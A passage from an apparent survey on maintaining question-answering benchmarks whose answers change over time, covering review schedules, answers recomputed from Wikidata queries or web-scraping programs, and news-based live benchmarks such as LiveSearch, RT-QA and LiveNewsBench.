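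FreshQA started with 150 fast-changing questions. If their answers last a year on average, weekly checks would leave one or two out of date at any moment, quarterly checks 17, and yearly checks 55. The real numbers would be higher, because some fast-changing answers last less than a year.

### Changes with a known date

The formula assumes that an answer is equally likely to change on any day, which isn't true of answers about awards and elections. The jury of the Spiel des Jahres chooses one winning board game each summer, so the answer to which game won most recently will change only when the jury names the next winner.

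For an answer like this, when the builder checks matters more than how often. A yearly check keeps the answer correct almost all the time if it falls on the day after the award, but leaves it wrong almost all the time if it falls on the day before. If the builder picks the day at random, the answer will be out of date for half the year on average, which is worse than the 37 percent the formula gives.

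Well-chosen review dates also save work. Weekly checks of 150 answers that each change once a year take 7,800 lookups a year to find 150 changes. Checking each answer only on its review date takes 150 lookups. Many questions could benefit, because Zhang and Choi found that a large share of the previous answers in their timelines had lasted about one year.

But a review date only covers changes that someone expects. A country's leader can resign or die between elections, so the item also needs a maximum interval between checks. A simple rule is to check it on the next scheduled date or after the interval *D* from the formula, whichever comes first. For an election, the scheduled date should be the day the winner takes office. If an event is postponed, the reviewer should set a new date at once, or the item may go unchecked for a full cycle.

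### Missed changes

Regular checks can still miss expired answers. Suppose a reviewer overlooks one in five, and the misses are independent. For answers that change once a year on average, the average share of stale answers rises from 1.0 to 1.4 percent with weekly checks and from 12 to 16 percent with quarterly ones. The increase is small with weekly checks because the next check, only a week later, usually catches the mistake.

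Misses in repeated checks often aren't independent. If a reviewer believes that an answer can't change, or relies on an out-of-date web page, the same outdated answer may survive every check. Using a different source or reviewer from time to time helps.

Vu and colleagues ask users to report anything the maintainers have missed, by email or in comments on the dataset's public spreadsheet. Users will probably report expired answers mostly when their own system disagrees with them, because groups look more closely at items their system got wrong. If the system repeats an expired answer, it is marked correct and the group has no reason to check the item.

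The study by Hu and colleagues has the same limitation. They examined cases that leading models had failed in FreshQA and two other benchmarks, and found that some of these failures were errors in the answer key. In 76 percent of the key errors, the answer had changed. In another 10 percent, the web page cited as evidence no longer supported the answer. A reviewer should therefore open the stored link at every check, even when the answer is still correct.

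### Disputed answers

Some questions depend on an unstated counting rule. In 2023, FreshQA listed five as the number of vehicle models Tesla offers, including the Semi, a truck. A new reviewer who counted only cars would change the answer to four even though Tesla's lineup had not changed, and a system that still answered five would be marked wrong. To prevent this, the maintainer can store the counting rule with the question.

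Rewriting the question is often better still, because the system is then given the rule too. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026) corrects 106 of the 1,082 items in a benchmark about long documents, and in 38 cases the correction was to the question. One question had asked for a company's "total debt", which could include or exclude several kinds of borrowing and leases. The first rewording, "all debt plus all lease liabilities", settled whether leases count but created a new doubt about $41 million of short-term borrowing that appeared only in a note. The final wording names the exact lines of the balance sheet.

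For every correction, the release contains the old entry, the new one and the reason, so users who disagree can see why the answer changed. Maintainers of a changing benchmark could do the same at each update and also note whether the fact changed or the old answer had been wrong. Without that note, someone comparing two versions can't tell how fast the facts are changing.

### Scores without a version

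By May 2025, "accuracy on FreshQA" could refer to any of at least 54 answer keys. Without a version date, a score is hard to interpret and nobody can repeat the marking. Yang, Song and colleagues give the date of their snapshot, which is enough for a reader to find the right key.

Hu and colleagues give the labels they used to choose their 49 questions, but not the date of their copy of FreshQA. They also list the year each question refers to, which is 2025 for 33 questions and 2026 for none. Their copy therefore probably dates from 2025, although the paper appeared in October 2026.

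One attempt to keep the old answers valid was to tell each model to answer as of the question's year, and to use the end of that year if it needed an exact date. A year is too coarse for questions whose answers change quickly. If the maintainers last checked an answer in May 2025 and it changed that October, the new answer is correct under this instruction, but the key still has the old one. It is safer to give the model the full date of the answer key, such as "as of 6 May 2025".

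### When maintainers stop

Hand updates depend on a few people. In late 2023, the acknowledgments on the FreshQA project page listed one person for helping with updates, and by October 2024 they listed five. If such a group moves on to other work, the last answer key stays online and looks the same as a current one.

*Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets* (2025) reports an outdated answer in WebQSP, a set of questions about facts in a knowledge base. The listed answer to "Who is the president of Peru now?" is Ollanta Humala, whose term ended in 2016.

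Stored review dates make an abandoned benchmark easier to reuse. A user can drop every item whose review date has passed and keep the rest after checking a sample of them for unexpected changes. This leaves mostly stable questions, so the remaining set is a weak test of current knowledge. To keep the changing questions too, the user can add the date of the last answer key to each of them and treat the benchmark as a frozen snapshot.

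## Recomputing answers by program

A maintainer who updates a benchmark by hand repeats each question's lookup at every check. If the maintainer can specify the lookup exactly, a program can do it instead. Each item then pairs the question with a program instead of a fixed gold answer, and running the program on the day of the test produces that day's answer.

### Stored queries

The oldest programs of this kind are queries on a knowledge base, or knowledge graph, which stores each fact as a subject, a property and a value, such as "Indonesia, head of state, Joko Widodo". Many benchmarks for systems that search knowledge bases contain a query for each question, usually in the query language SPARQL. Their builders ran the queries once and stored the results as gold answers.

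*CBench* (Orogat, Liu and El-Roby, 2021) collected 17 benchmarks of this type and found that most of the knowledge bases had newer versions than the ones used to make the answer keys. Its software reruns the stored queries on the version that the tested system uses, so that the system and the answer key draw on the same facts.

Programs can't recompute the answers for every benchmark. Five of the 17 include no queries, so people would have to renew the answers by hand. Some queries are no longer valid SPARQL because the language has changed. Others no longer return anything because DBpedia, a knowledge base extracted from Wikipedia, has changed its properties. A query for the airlines in the SkyTeam alliance checks both "alliance" and "Alliance", because DBpedia once had both properties. DBpedia later dropped "Alliance". The SkyTeam query still works, but a query that used only "Alliance"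 would now return nothing.

A knowledge base can also shut down. Several of the benchmarks depend on Freebase, which Google retired in 2015. One of them, WebQSP, still lists Ollanta Humala as president of Peru, and rerunning its query on the last copy of Freebase would return Humala again. Rerunning a query also does not help if the answer never fitted the question. *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets* gives the example of a WebQSP question that asks where Andy Murray started playing tennis and has the gold answer 2005.

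### How a query finds the current answer

*PAT-Questions* (Meem, Rashid and colleagues, 2024) was designed from the start so that its answers could be recomputed. Its 6,172 questions are about the present, and each has a query on Wikidata, which volunteers edit. Of these questions, 2,882 need one fact, such as which team a footballer plays for now or played for before that, and the other 3,290 need two.

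One of the two-fact questions asks for the spouse of Indonesia's current head of state. The first query finds the head of state. Its main parts, slightly simplified, are these:

| Part of the query | Effect |
|---|---|
| `wd:Q252 p:P35 ?s` | finds all statements about the head of state (P35) of Indonesia (Q252) |
| `?s ps:P35 ?person` | reads the person's name from each statement |
| `?s pq:P580 ?start` | keeps only statements with a start date |
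| `FILTER NOT EXISTS { ?s pq:P582 ?end }` | removes statements with an end date |
| `ORDER BY DESC(?start)` | puts the most recent start date first |

For the December 2023 answer key, the first query returned Joko Widodo, and a second query, for Widodo's spouse, returned Iriana. An update has to run both queries in order, because the second contains the result of the first. If the program reran only the second, the answer would still be Iriana after Widodo had left office.

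Prabowo Subianto, who is divorced, succeeded Widodo as president of Indonesia in October 2024. The correct response was then that the president had no spouse, but a query for a current marriage returns only an empty list. The list would also be empty if Prabowo had remarried and nobody had added the marriage to Wikidata. Meem and colleagues removed questions whose queries found no answer, so the benchmark can't test whether a system can identify a question that has no answer.

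Wikidata keeps former office holders along with their dates, so queries can also reconstruct past answers. Meem and colleagues used a copy of Wikidata from the end of 2023 to produce answer keys for December 2021 and December 2023. Zhang and Choi had to pay crowdworkers to write down this kind of history for SituatedQA.

The main advantage of recomputing answers by program is that it saves labor. Checking 6,172 answers by hand every quarter would take almost 25,000 lookups a year. Meem and colleagues instead promised quarterly updates from an automatic job. They also checked 1,000 answers by hand but did not report how many were wrong.

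The queries limit which questions the benchmark can include. Every one-fact question uses one of nine properties: sports team, position, employer, political party, head coach, chairperson, head of government, head of state and owner. Filling in templates automatically also produces some odd questions. One asks for the chief executive of Ken Murphy's current employer, and the gold answer is Ken Murphy, who runs the supermarket company Tesco.

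Systems from early 2024 did very badly on the two-fact questions. Microsoft's New Bing, which could search the web, answered only 9 of 50 correctly. Search agents have since improved so much that this result is only of historical interest.

### When the knowledge base is behind or wrong

A query can return only what Wikidata's editors have entered. Suppose again that B replaces A as leader of X on 1 July. The result then depends on how far the editors have got:

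| What editors have entered | Query for the current leader | Query for the previous leader |
|---|---|---|
| nothing yet | A | A's predecessor |
| only A's end date | nothing | A |
| B with a start date, no end date for A | B, followed by A | A's predecessor |
| B without a start date, and A's end date | nothing | A |
| everything | B | A |

When the program returns an empty result, the maintainer at least knows that something needs checking. A wrong answer such as "A" or "A's predecessor" looks like any other answer, so nobody will notice the error.

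Qian, Belyi and colleagues at Apple (2023) measured how long such delays last in *Open Domain Knowledge Extraction for Knowledge Graphs*, using facts sampled from questions that people had asked a virtual assistant. Wikidata was behind Wikipedia by 69 days on average, and by 85 days for facts that came up in complaints on social media.

The formula for hand checks also works for a delay in the source. With *L* for the delay and *m* again for the mean interval between changes, the share of outdated answers, even if the program runs constantly, is

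1 − e^(−*L*/*m*).

With a delay of 69 days, 17 percent of the answers that change once a year would be out of date at any moment, and about 4 percent of those that change every five years. With quarterly reruns instead of constant ones, the 17 percent would rise to 27. A person who checked the answers that change once a year against a current source every week would leave only 1 percent of them out of date.

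The 69-day average probably overstates the delay for heads of government, whose entries volunteers tend to update quickly. Qian and colleagues found that height, population and net worth were among the facts most often out of date. PAT-Questions also includes questions about the employers of little-known people, whose entries could take much longer than 69 days to update.

Wikidata can also be more up to date than Wikipedia. In *Detecting Knowledge Inconsistencies Across Text, Tables, and Knowledge Graphs*, Wei, Ehrhart and Troncy (2026) compared Wikidata with answers from existing question sets based on Wikipedia tables. One question asks when the finale of the series *Designated Survivor* was. The older answer was May 2018, when the second season ended, while Wikidata had June 2019, when the third and last season ended.

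Other results were incomplete or wrong. For the cast of *Pirates of the Caribbean*, the query returned only Johnny Depp, although the Wikipedia-based answer listed seven actors. For the fastest runner in the first semi-final of the men's 100 metres at the 2012 Olympics, the query returned Usain Bolt instead of Justin Gatlin, who ran 9.82 seconds, because Wikidata did not distinguish between the semi-finals. Rerunning either query every day would have repeated the error.

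Names also cause errors, since two people or places can share one. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) estimates the size of language models from how many obscure facts they know. Of its 1,400 test questions, 557 came from Wikidata. Li adds an identifying detail, such as a country or year, to questions that name an entity, but filters for shared names and ambiguous labels still removed 89 of the 1,400.

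A recomputed answer can also change because of a late edit rather than a recent change in the world. If an editor adds B in September, the answer changes in September even though B took office in July. *How Stable is Knowledge Base Knowledge?* (2022) uses timestamps and signs of bulk editing to separate such late entries from real changes. It also found that the number of past edits was useless for predicting real-world change. A builder who wants to know how often answers change should therefore use the start and end dates in the statements rather than the number of edits.

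### LiveSearch: a new answer key every day

LiveSearch takes its answers from a commercial financial data service, which does not rely on volunteers to add new figures. Wang and colleagues store each item as three parts: the question, a program that requests data and extracts one value, and a rule for deciding whether a system's answer matches that value.

Each item is built starting from its answer. Software requests data from the service and lists the values that a program could extract. A language model selects the kinds of value worth asking about and writes the question, but it cannot change which value the program extracts. To catch misunderstandings, the model must also give the answer, and the software rejects the item if a numeric answer differs from the extracted value by more than 1 percent.

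The software also rejects any question that contains an absolute date. Questions refer to "the most recent trading day" or "the latest disclosed reporting period", and the dates appear only in the program, where a daily job rewrites them. For every item, the day's snapshot of the answer key includes the formatted answer, the unrounded value, the exact request and the period that the value describes.

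If a question has no data on a given day, for example because nobody made a large block trade in the relevant share, the job leaves it out. In August 2026 Wang and colleagues set the pool at 153 questions, about 110 of which have an answer on a typical day. If one of that day's answers is then missing or marked as an error, the scoring run stops instead of using an older value.

One item is about the trading volume of the Hong Kong share 08033.HK. For the same question, the program returned 372,000 shares on 14 September 2026 and 50,000 on both 15 and 16 September. A system that had memorized the first answer would have been wrong on both later days.

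### How quickly a copied key expires

On all three of those days, 109 questions had an answer, and the answers to 76 of them (70 percent) changed at least once. To test how much a leaked answer key would help a system, Wang and colleagues submitted each day's gold answers as if they were a system's answers for the following day. The first day's answers were wrong for 66 of the 109 questions on the second day, and the second day's answers were wrong for 68 on the third.

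A copy of the previous day's answer key would therefore still have scored 39 and 38 percent. The first day's key scored 35 percent on the third day. Recomputing the answers daily makes a leaked key much less useful, but a benchmark builder who wants to rule out memorized answers should also report the score on only the items whose answers changed.

The 70 percent figure is not an estimate for financial questions in general, because Wang and colleagues chose the pool from values they expected to change daily, and half of the 109 questions use price and volume records for Hong Kong shares. All 18 answers from the same kind of records for US shares changed, while interest rates hardly moved.

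Rounding also affects the count. The published answer changed for 76 questions, but the unrounded value changed for 77. The extra case is the opening price of the share 00361.HK, which fell from 0.039 to 0.038 Hong Kong dollars but was published as 0.04 on all three days.

Rounding can also make an old answer correct again. For the share 01022.HK, the price change was −0.01, then 0.005, then −0.005 dollars. The gold answers were rounded to −0.01, 0.01 and −0.01, so the first day's answer was correct again on the third day, although the actual change was only half as large. An old answer can still pass after the gold answer changes, because most items accept small numerical differences, but an answer with the wrong sign always fails. At each of the two daily steps, one gold answer changed so little that the old one still passed.

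### Three dates behind one answer

Wang and colleagues distinguish the benchmark date, which is the day of the answer key, from the date in the program's request and the date of the observation that comes back. In the key for 16 September 2026, these could all differ:

| Item | Date in the request | Date of the observation |
|---|---|---|
| trading volume of 08033.HK | 16 September | 15 September |
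| US share prices | 15 September | 15 September |
| interest rate on renminbi deposits | 16 September | 15 January |

For US shares, the program requests data from the last completed trading session, because the current one isn't final yet. The deposit rate had stayed at 1.30 percent since January.

The observation date helps a maintainer judge an unchanged answer. Of the 33 answers that stayed the same, 17 had a new observation date at some point, so the service had delivered new data that gave the same result. The other 16 had no new observation. That is normal for a deposit rate, but it would also happen if the data service had stopped updating. To tell these cases apart, a maintainer needs to know how often each figure should be published.

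### RT-QA: reading answers from web pages

Few subjects have a data service that provides all their figures in structured form, so Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Real-Time Question Answering via Executable Code Workflows*, wrote programs that read ordinary web pages. Their benchmark, RT-QA, has 320 Chinese questions by their count, although the published breakdown adds up to 322. The questions cover 12 subjects, including weather, sport, public safety and cultural events.

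An agent based on Claude 4.5 receives the address of a suitable website. It examines the page, writes a question whose answer changes, and then writes and runs a Python program to extract the answer. It compares the result with a screenshot of the page. The agent produced a program in 71 percent of attempts, and 96.3 percent of those programs passed a manual check, so about 68 percent of attempts led to a usable item. The failures probably bias the benchmark toward websites that programs can read easily.

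People then made some questions harder without changing the program. For example, they replaced "Beijing" in a weather question with a description of a conference that took place there. The harder questions reuse the programs written for the 154 direct ones, so the whole benchmark depends on roughly 154 programs, and one faulty program can invalidate several questions.

Zhou and colleagues estimate that writing and maintaining such a program by hand takes about four hours per item. With the agent, a person spends about three minutes, mainly on the final check. This time saving is the strongest argument for the method, because it makes frequent updates practical for subjects that Wikidata and financial services cover poorly.

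They tested eight models from 10 to 15 January 2026, running each program at the same time as the model. ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.8 had the best average, 46.5 percent, followed by GLM-4.7 with 45.2 percent. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 41.0 percent. The six newer models that Wang and colleagues tested on LiveSearch scored between 70.9 and 76.7 percent with ordinary web search, but the questions differ too much to compare the scores directly.

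The marking seems reliable. In a check of 109 responses, the model judge agreed with people on all of them in two runs and on 108 in a third. But this only shows that the judge compared responses with the gold answers correctly. Zhou and colleagues do not report how many gold answers were wrong during the test, so some of the models' apparent failures may be correct responses marked against wrong gold answers.

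### How often the programs break

When a website changes its layout, the program may look for the answer in a place that no longer exists. About 5 percent of RT-QA's programs needed repair during the six-day test period. If breakdowns continued at that rate and were spread at random, 96 percent of the programs would break at least once within a year (1 − 0.95^(365/6) ≈ 0.96). Six days is too short for a good forecast, and some sites probably change much more often than others, but builders should plan for continual repairs.

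A second agent repairs any program that stops with an error, returns an empty result or gives an obviously invalid answer. It examines the current page, corrects the code and tests it. It is told not to change the question or the answer format, and not to replace a real lookup with fixed data. Zhou and colleagues report that it got every broken program running again. They do not report having people recheck the repaired answers, and a program can run without errors and still extract the wrong number.

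The more serious problem is a program that fails without triggering a repair. The paper's example asks whether there are any performances at the National Centre for the Performing Arts in Beijing tomorrow. The program collects the calendar links with tomorrow's date and, if there are none, answers that no performances are scheduled. If the website is redesigned and the program can no longer find any calendar links, it will answer "no performances" every day. This doesn't trigger a repair because the answer isn't an error or an empty result, and it doesn't look invalid.

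The program can also match too many links. As printed, one of its tests for 1 November accepts any link that contains "11.1", including one that contains "11.15". The two sample answers, from runs on 31 October and 1 November 2025, also both give tomorrow's date as 1 November, though the second should be 2 November. The first reports no performances and the second lists three. This may be only a misprint, but an automatic check for crashes would not catch this kind of mistake.

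Several precautions would make silent failures rarer:

- The program should confirm that it has found the calendar before it reports an empty day. Otherwise it should stop with an error.
- The builder can set an expected range for each item. A theater with no performances for two weeks, or a country with three new leaders in a month, should get a manual check.
- The job should save a copy of the page with every answer. By the next day the page may have changed, and nobody could otherwise check the old answer.
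- People should look up a random sample of answers at regular intervals without seeing the program's result. If all of 100 sampled answers are correct, the 95 percent interval for the error rate still extends to 3.6 percent.

### When the program answers a different question

A program needs an exact definition of the answer, and a short question in ordinary language often doesn't give one. CBench includes a question asking whether any digital cameras have a certain maximum aperture. Most people would answer yes or no, but the original gold answer is a list of cameras, because that is what the query returns.

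Many of the errors that Wang and colleagues found in LiveSearch are of this kind. Agents usually searched enough but used a different definition from the program's. Some calculated the daily trading value of US shares by multiplying the volume by the closing price, while the data service reports the actual value of the trades. Past prices of Hong Kong shares depend on how a website adjusts them for dividends and share splits. For a rarely traded share, the program uses the last day with any trades, but agents reported the zero shown for the current day.

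Some of these are mistakes by the agents. Others are the fault of the question, if it doesn't specify the method and a reader could reasonably choose another one. Wang and colleagues treat all of them as failures to match the question's definition. They use automatic checks to compare the question with the program in several ways, but they don't report having people answer the questions independently, which would show whether the wording is clear enough.

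In a pilot test of 86 questions, all eleven models failed to solve the same ten. Those ten could simply be hard, or the program's definition could be impossible to guess from the text. Wang and colleagues drop the types of question that every model in a preliminary test solved. As with SimpleQA Verified, choosing harder questions also makes doubtful gold answers more common, so the builder should start by having people check the questions that no model solves.

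The period covered by a phrase like "the past three days" depends on the time zone. One RT-QA question asks which NBA team scored the most points in that period. The Charlotte Hornets scored 150 against Utah on the evening of 10 January 2026, when it was already 11 January in Beijing, and the search results in a published log give both dates. RT-QA's programs take the time from the computer they run on, so the answer could depend on that computer's time zone. LiveSearch avoids this problem by giving its programs the benchmark date. When answers come from web pages, the question should name the time zone, or the builder should choose periods that don't end close to an event.

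### Depending on one source

All these benchmarks take the correct answer to each item from a single source. This makes the marking consistent, since nobody has to decide between conflicting figures. But if the source is wrong, any system that finds the right answer elsewhere is marked wrong. Qian and colleagues found, for example, that Wikidata listed the basketball player Giannis Antetokounmpo at 211 centimetres, while Wikipedia and the NBA's website listed him at 213.

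Access to the source also determines who can maintain a benchmark. Anyone can rerun the queries for PAT-Questions, and researchers can add their own websites to RT-QA. LiveSearch's data service is proprietary, so outside researchers can use the saved answer keys but cannot produce a new one or check an old one against the original data. Wang and colleagues offer controlled access to the evaluation and describe the service's inputs and outputs. If the company stopped the daily job, however, nobody could renew the answers as designed.

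The tested system may also have worse access to web pages than the program. In RT-QA, programs open pages in a full browser, while the models used a separate page-reading service. In one published log, this service failed to open one page of a lottery website, then read the winning numbers from another page of the same site. A benchmark builder should therefore confirm that the tested system's own tools can open at least one page with the answer, because otherwise the question tests the page reader as well as the model.

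## Collecting new questions from recent events

Updating only a benchmark's answers keeps the same questions in use for years, and newer models may know many of the current answers from training. Builders who want to test search can instead write questions about events after the models' training cutoffs. Their main task is then to write enough good questions and replace them before the next models have learned about the events.

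### RealTime QA

*REALTIME QA* (Kasai, Sakaguchi and colleagues, 2022) took its questions from the weekly news quizzes that CNN, USA Today and the British magazine The Week publish. Each quiz has about ten multiple-choice questions. Every Saturday at 3 a.m. GMT, the project posted about 30 questions, along with articles that a Google search of the three outlets had found for each one. Research groups could use those articles or search for their own. They had to submit their answers before the next set appeared, and the website published each score with its time of submission.

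Between 17 June 2022 and 2 June 2023, Kasai and colleagues ran six systems of their own on 1,470 questions. The best system used OpenAI's GPT-3. The table shows the percentage of questions it answered correctly with different documents. When no answer options were given, an answer counted as correct only if it matched the gold answer exactly.

| Documents given to GPT-3 | With answer options | Without options |
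|---|---|---|
| none | 44.9 | 15.3 |
| Wikipedia from December 2018 | 43.9 | 13.3 |
| news articles found with Google | 66.5 | 34.6 |

Kasai and colleagues' main finding was that GPT-3 could often replace an outdated answer when given a recent article. If the articles didn't contain the answer, GPT-3 tended to give the outdated one. They checked the answers from the first six weeks by hand and judged that 34 percent were wrong because of failed searches and 13 percent because of misreading. People with access to Google answered 96.7 percent of a sample of 300 questions correctly.

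In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested six chatbots in February 2026 on 2,100 multiple-choice questions about same-day BBC news in six languages. The best, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, scored 95.6 percent. On one day's questions in April, the average for all six fell from 86.9 percent to about 71 percent when they had to answer without options.

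Scores on RealTime QA also depended on when in the week a system searched. In the first six weeks, GPT-3's accuracy held steady or improved for about a day after the questions came out, then dropped substantially as the search engine began to return articles about later events.

A set of 30 questions is also small. With *p* for the share of correct answers and *n* for the number of questions, the usual 95 percent interval is

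*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

A score of 66.5 percent has a margin of error of ±17 points for one week and ±2.4 points for the whole year. A weekly result could therefore distinguish only systems whose scores are far apart.

The regular questions seem to have ended in December 2023 or January 2024. In 2026, Suzgun and colleagues still described the benchmark as releasing a new batch every week, probably because the original paper describes it that way. Anyone planning to use a "live" benchmark should check the date of its latest questions.

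### How LiveNewsBench produces its questions

RealTime QA could publish only as many questions as the quizzes contained. For LiveNewsBench, Zhang and colleagues had language models write the questions, in six steps:

1. Take major events from Wikipedia's archive of current events.
2. Collect articles about each event. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 turns Wikipedia's summary into a search query, and a program searches about 100 news outlets for articles from three days before the event to 11 days after it. The program adds the articles that Wikipedia cites, and GPT-4.1 removes any about something else. This leaves an average of 5.3 articles per event.
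3. Write a question. GPT-5.1 reads all the articles about one event, drafts several questions with answers and picks the best. The question has to draw on more than one article, and its answer has to be short, objective and unlikely to change. If the articles don't allow such a question, GPT-5.1 skips the event.
4. Check the answer. GPT-5.1 answers the question again from the same articles, and the item survives only if the two answers agree.
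5. Check the rules. GPT-5.1 compares the item with a reworded version of its instructions.
6. Have a person accept or reject the item without editing it.

The first release has more than 600 questions for training search systems, about events from May to September 2025. Another 170 questions from October are for validation, and 340 from November and December form the test set. Zhang and colleagues estimate the total cost at $700, or about 63 cents per question.

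One of the researchers carried out the last step until 200 test questions had passed, and rejected about 15 percent of the items that had survived every automatic check. An outside researcher then judged 100 items, rejected 19, and agreed with the first researcher on 92. If the first researcher had rejected 15 of those 100, then both rejected the same 13, and the outside researcher rejected six of the 85 that the first had accepted. A second reader might therefore reject about 7 percent of the human-verified set.

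Zhang and colleagues consider the unchecked questions good enough too, because six models ranked in the same order on all 340 test questions as on the 200 verified ones. But the 340 include the 200, so if both sets of scores come from the same runs, subtraction gives the models' results on the other 140. Gemini 3 Pro scored 60.5 percent on the verified questions but about 73 percent on the others, where it would have ranked second instead of fourth. GPT-4.1 scored 72.5 percent on the verified questions and about 64 percent on the others. Chance could explain part of these differences, but it is safer to rank systems on the verified questions.

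The questions also require less step-by-step searching than the instructions suggest. When Zhang and colleagues allowed only one search, GPT-5.2 and GPT-4.1 each answered 62.5 percent correctly. With seven searches, GPT-5.2 reached 74.5 percent and GPT-4.1 reached 66.5 percent. One search can return several articles, so a question may well combine facts from two of them. But these models seldom had to use the results of one search to plan the next.

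### Whether the quarterly updates have appeared

Zhang and colleagues promised quarterly updates to the automatically generated sets "for the foreseeable future", and to the human-verified set for at least two years, depending on interest. In their abstract for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, they still call the benchmark "regularly updated".

It is unclear whether LiveNewsBench has been updated since its first release. Braintrust, a company that sells evaluation software, published a test called *You.com vs built-in web search* on 31 August 2026. It used LiveNewsBench questions about events from May to December 2025, the months covered by the first release, although at least one quarterly update should have appeared by August. A newer set may exist, but Braintrust's choice suggests that the first was still in use eight months after the last events it covers.

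### Testing without search

To show that older benchmarks no longer test searching well, Zhang and colleagues gave several models questions from LiveNewsBench and FreshQA without internet access. These are four of the results, in percent:

| Model | FreshQA, all 600 | FreshQA, 154 fast-changing | LiveNewsBench, 200 verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.3 | 46.8 | 20.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.2 | 47.4 | 21.5 |
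| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 70.8 | 42.9 | 13.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.7 | 34.4 | 14.0 |

Zhang and colleagues attribute the high FreshQA scores to memorization. But the 74.3 percent doesn't prove that Gemini had memorized the test's answers, because FreshQA deliberately includes questions whose answers never change and questions with false premises. A well-informed model should get many of these right without searching. Taking out the fast-changing questions leaves 446, and Gemini's score on them works out at

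(0.743 × 600 − 0.468 × 154) / 446 ≈ 84 percent.

Gemini's score of 46.8 percent on fast-changing questions is more of a problem for FreshQA, though it doesn't prove that answers leaked either. Some of those answers may not have changed since Gemini's training cutoff, and the model can guess others.

Guessing also explains some of the correct answers on LiveNewsBench. One question asks which US agency struck a Venezuelan dock allegedly used to load drug-smuggling boats. Several leading models answered the CIA, apparently because of the agency's history of covert operations abroad. Questions about major news often have a plausible answer, so accuracy without search can stay well above zero even if a model has seen nothing about the event.

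LiveNewsBench accepts only questions with settled answers, so it tests new facts but not facts that have changed. Zhang and colleagues say they are working on an extension with changing answers. Some of the supposedly settled answers still change in practice. In Braintrust's test, search systems did worst on questions about disasters and accidents, where reported casualty and damage figures change as a story develops. They answered 74.6 percent of those questions correctly, compared with 88.1 percent of questions about sport.

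### Questions from changes in a knowledge base

A program can look for facts that are new in a knowledge base instead of reading the news. *LIVESEARCHBENCH* (2025), which is separate from the similarly named LiveSearch, does this by comparing two snapshots of Wikidata.

The program first extracts the changes. Write *G*₀ for the set of facts in the older snapshot and *G*₁ for the set in the newer one. The new facts are those in *G*₁ but not in *G*₀:

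new facts = *G*₁ \ *G*₀.

If B replaces A as leader of X, "X, leader, B" is one of them. The paper adds a second formula for changed facts, which selects any fact in *G*₁ whose subject and property had a different value in *G*₀. Taken literally, this would also select some unchanged facts. If a person has the same two children in both snapshots, each child differs from the other, so both would count as changes. The paper's outline of the program avoids this problem by using only the first formula, which already includes every new value.

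Next, the program filters out properties that don't make sensible questions, such as images, along with ambiguous names, entries with missing information and statements that Wikidata's editors have marked as deprecated.

It then writes questions at three levels:

- Level 1 asks for a single fact. An example is the country that will host the conference ICLR 2026, which is Brazil.
- Level 2 adds conditions until only one answer fits, as in "Which football player has played for Real Madrid, Juventus, and Al Nassr?"
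- Level 3 replaces a detail with something vaguer, such as "a Saudi Arabian club" for Al Nassr, and adds another fact to keep the answer unique.

Finally, the program runs a query to confirm that exactly one answer exists in the newer snapshot. It repeats the check after turning the query into an English sentence, because rewording can make a question ambiguous.

The check shows only that the answer is unique in Wikidata. If editors have entered only one of two correct answers, the question passes and the missing answer counts as wrong. As with recomputed answers, a late edit can make an old fact look new. The paper's example question about the three football clubs has been answerable since Cristiano Ronaldo joined Al Nassr around the start of 2023.

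### The gap between 2021 and 2025

LiveSearchBench has two sets of 300 questions, one based on changes between September and December 2021 and the other on changes between May and August 2025. Five doctoral researchers reviewed all 600 questions. The tested models were small models from 2024, whose training data probably included many of the 2021 facts but none of the 2025 facts.

Average accuracy fell from 28.8 percent on the 2021 set to 12.2 percent on the 2025 set for models with 3 billion parameters, and from 35.1 to 16.9 percent for models with 7 or 14 billion. These averages include systems with and without search. The results for the largest model, Qwen2.5-14B, show the difference between them:

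| Method | 2021 set | 2025 set | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| no search | 20.9 | 7.0 | 13.9 |
| ordinary retrieval | 52.8 | 26.6 | 26.2 |
| Search-R1, trained to search | 54.8 | 28.4 | 26.4 |

The paper attributes the drop mainly to facts missing from the models' memory, though it acknowledges that the two sets may differ in difficulty. But the systems with search lost almost twice as many points as the model without it. If missing knowledge were the only difference, search should have made up for some of the loss, so the answers to the 2025 questions must also have been harder to find.

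One likely reason is that the 2021 facts had almost four years to gain web coverage, while those from 2025 had only a few months. Another is that the 2025 set may include more obscure people and organizations. For the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models, single-fact questions from 2025 were slightly harder than Level 2 questions, at 18.8 and 21.0 percent. According to the paper, single-fact questions tend to be about rare or newly added subjects with little coverage, while the extra conditions at Level 2 help a search find the right subject.

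The gap in scores between old and new questions combines the effects of newness, obscurity and the amount of material online. To separate them, a benchmark builder could match old and new questions by how many web pages mention the subject. Giving the models a page that contains the answer would show how much of the gap comes from failed searches.

### EvoBrowseComp

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EvoBrowseComp*, automated the writing of much harder questions, 400 in English and 400 in Chinese. Starting from a person, product or event in recent news, the language model DeepSeek-V3.2 searches the web for related facts, combines them into a question and revises it over at least five rounds. Other agents based on the same model check the new facts against further sources and discard older facts that are too well known. They also map the question's reasoning to find unnecessary clues and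 shortcuts to the answer. Some clues may be older, but the answer must depend on information that first appeared in 2026.

Six models then attempt each finished question three times with search. Wang and colleagues drop a question as too easy if all six models answer it correctly. They also drop it if more than 80 percent of the 18 attempts give the same wrong answer, since that answer may also be valid. People checked 400 of the remaining questions and found no fault with 87.8 percent of them. The rest had incorrect evidence or unclear wording.

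Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest in English, with 46.2 percent with search and 9.0 percent without it. People with a browser and two hours per question solved 22 percent of a sample from both languages.

Wang and colleagues plan to update the benchmark once a year. Each update will begin by testing the strongest available models on the old questions, without tools, and removing the questions that most of the models answer correctly. The program will then write new questions about more recent facts. LiveBench, a benchmark for reasoning, mathematics and coding, also replaces only some of its questions at a time.

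As with other ways of making a benchmark harder, removing the questions that models can answer makes wrong gold answers more common. Suppose that 12 percent of the questions are faulty, that models never match the gold answers to these, and that an update removes half of the sound ones. The faulty share of the old questions that remain is then

12 / (12 + 44) ≈ 21 percent.

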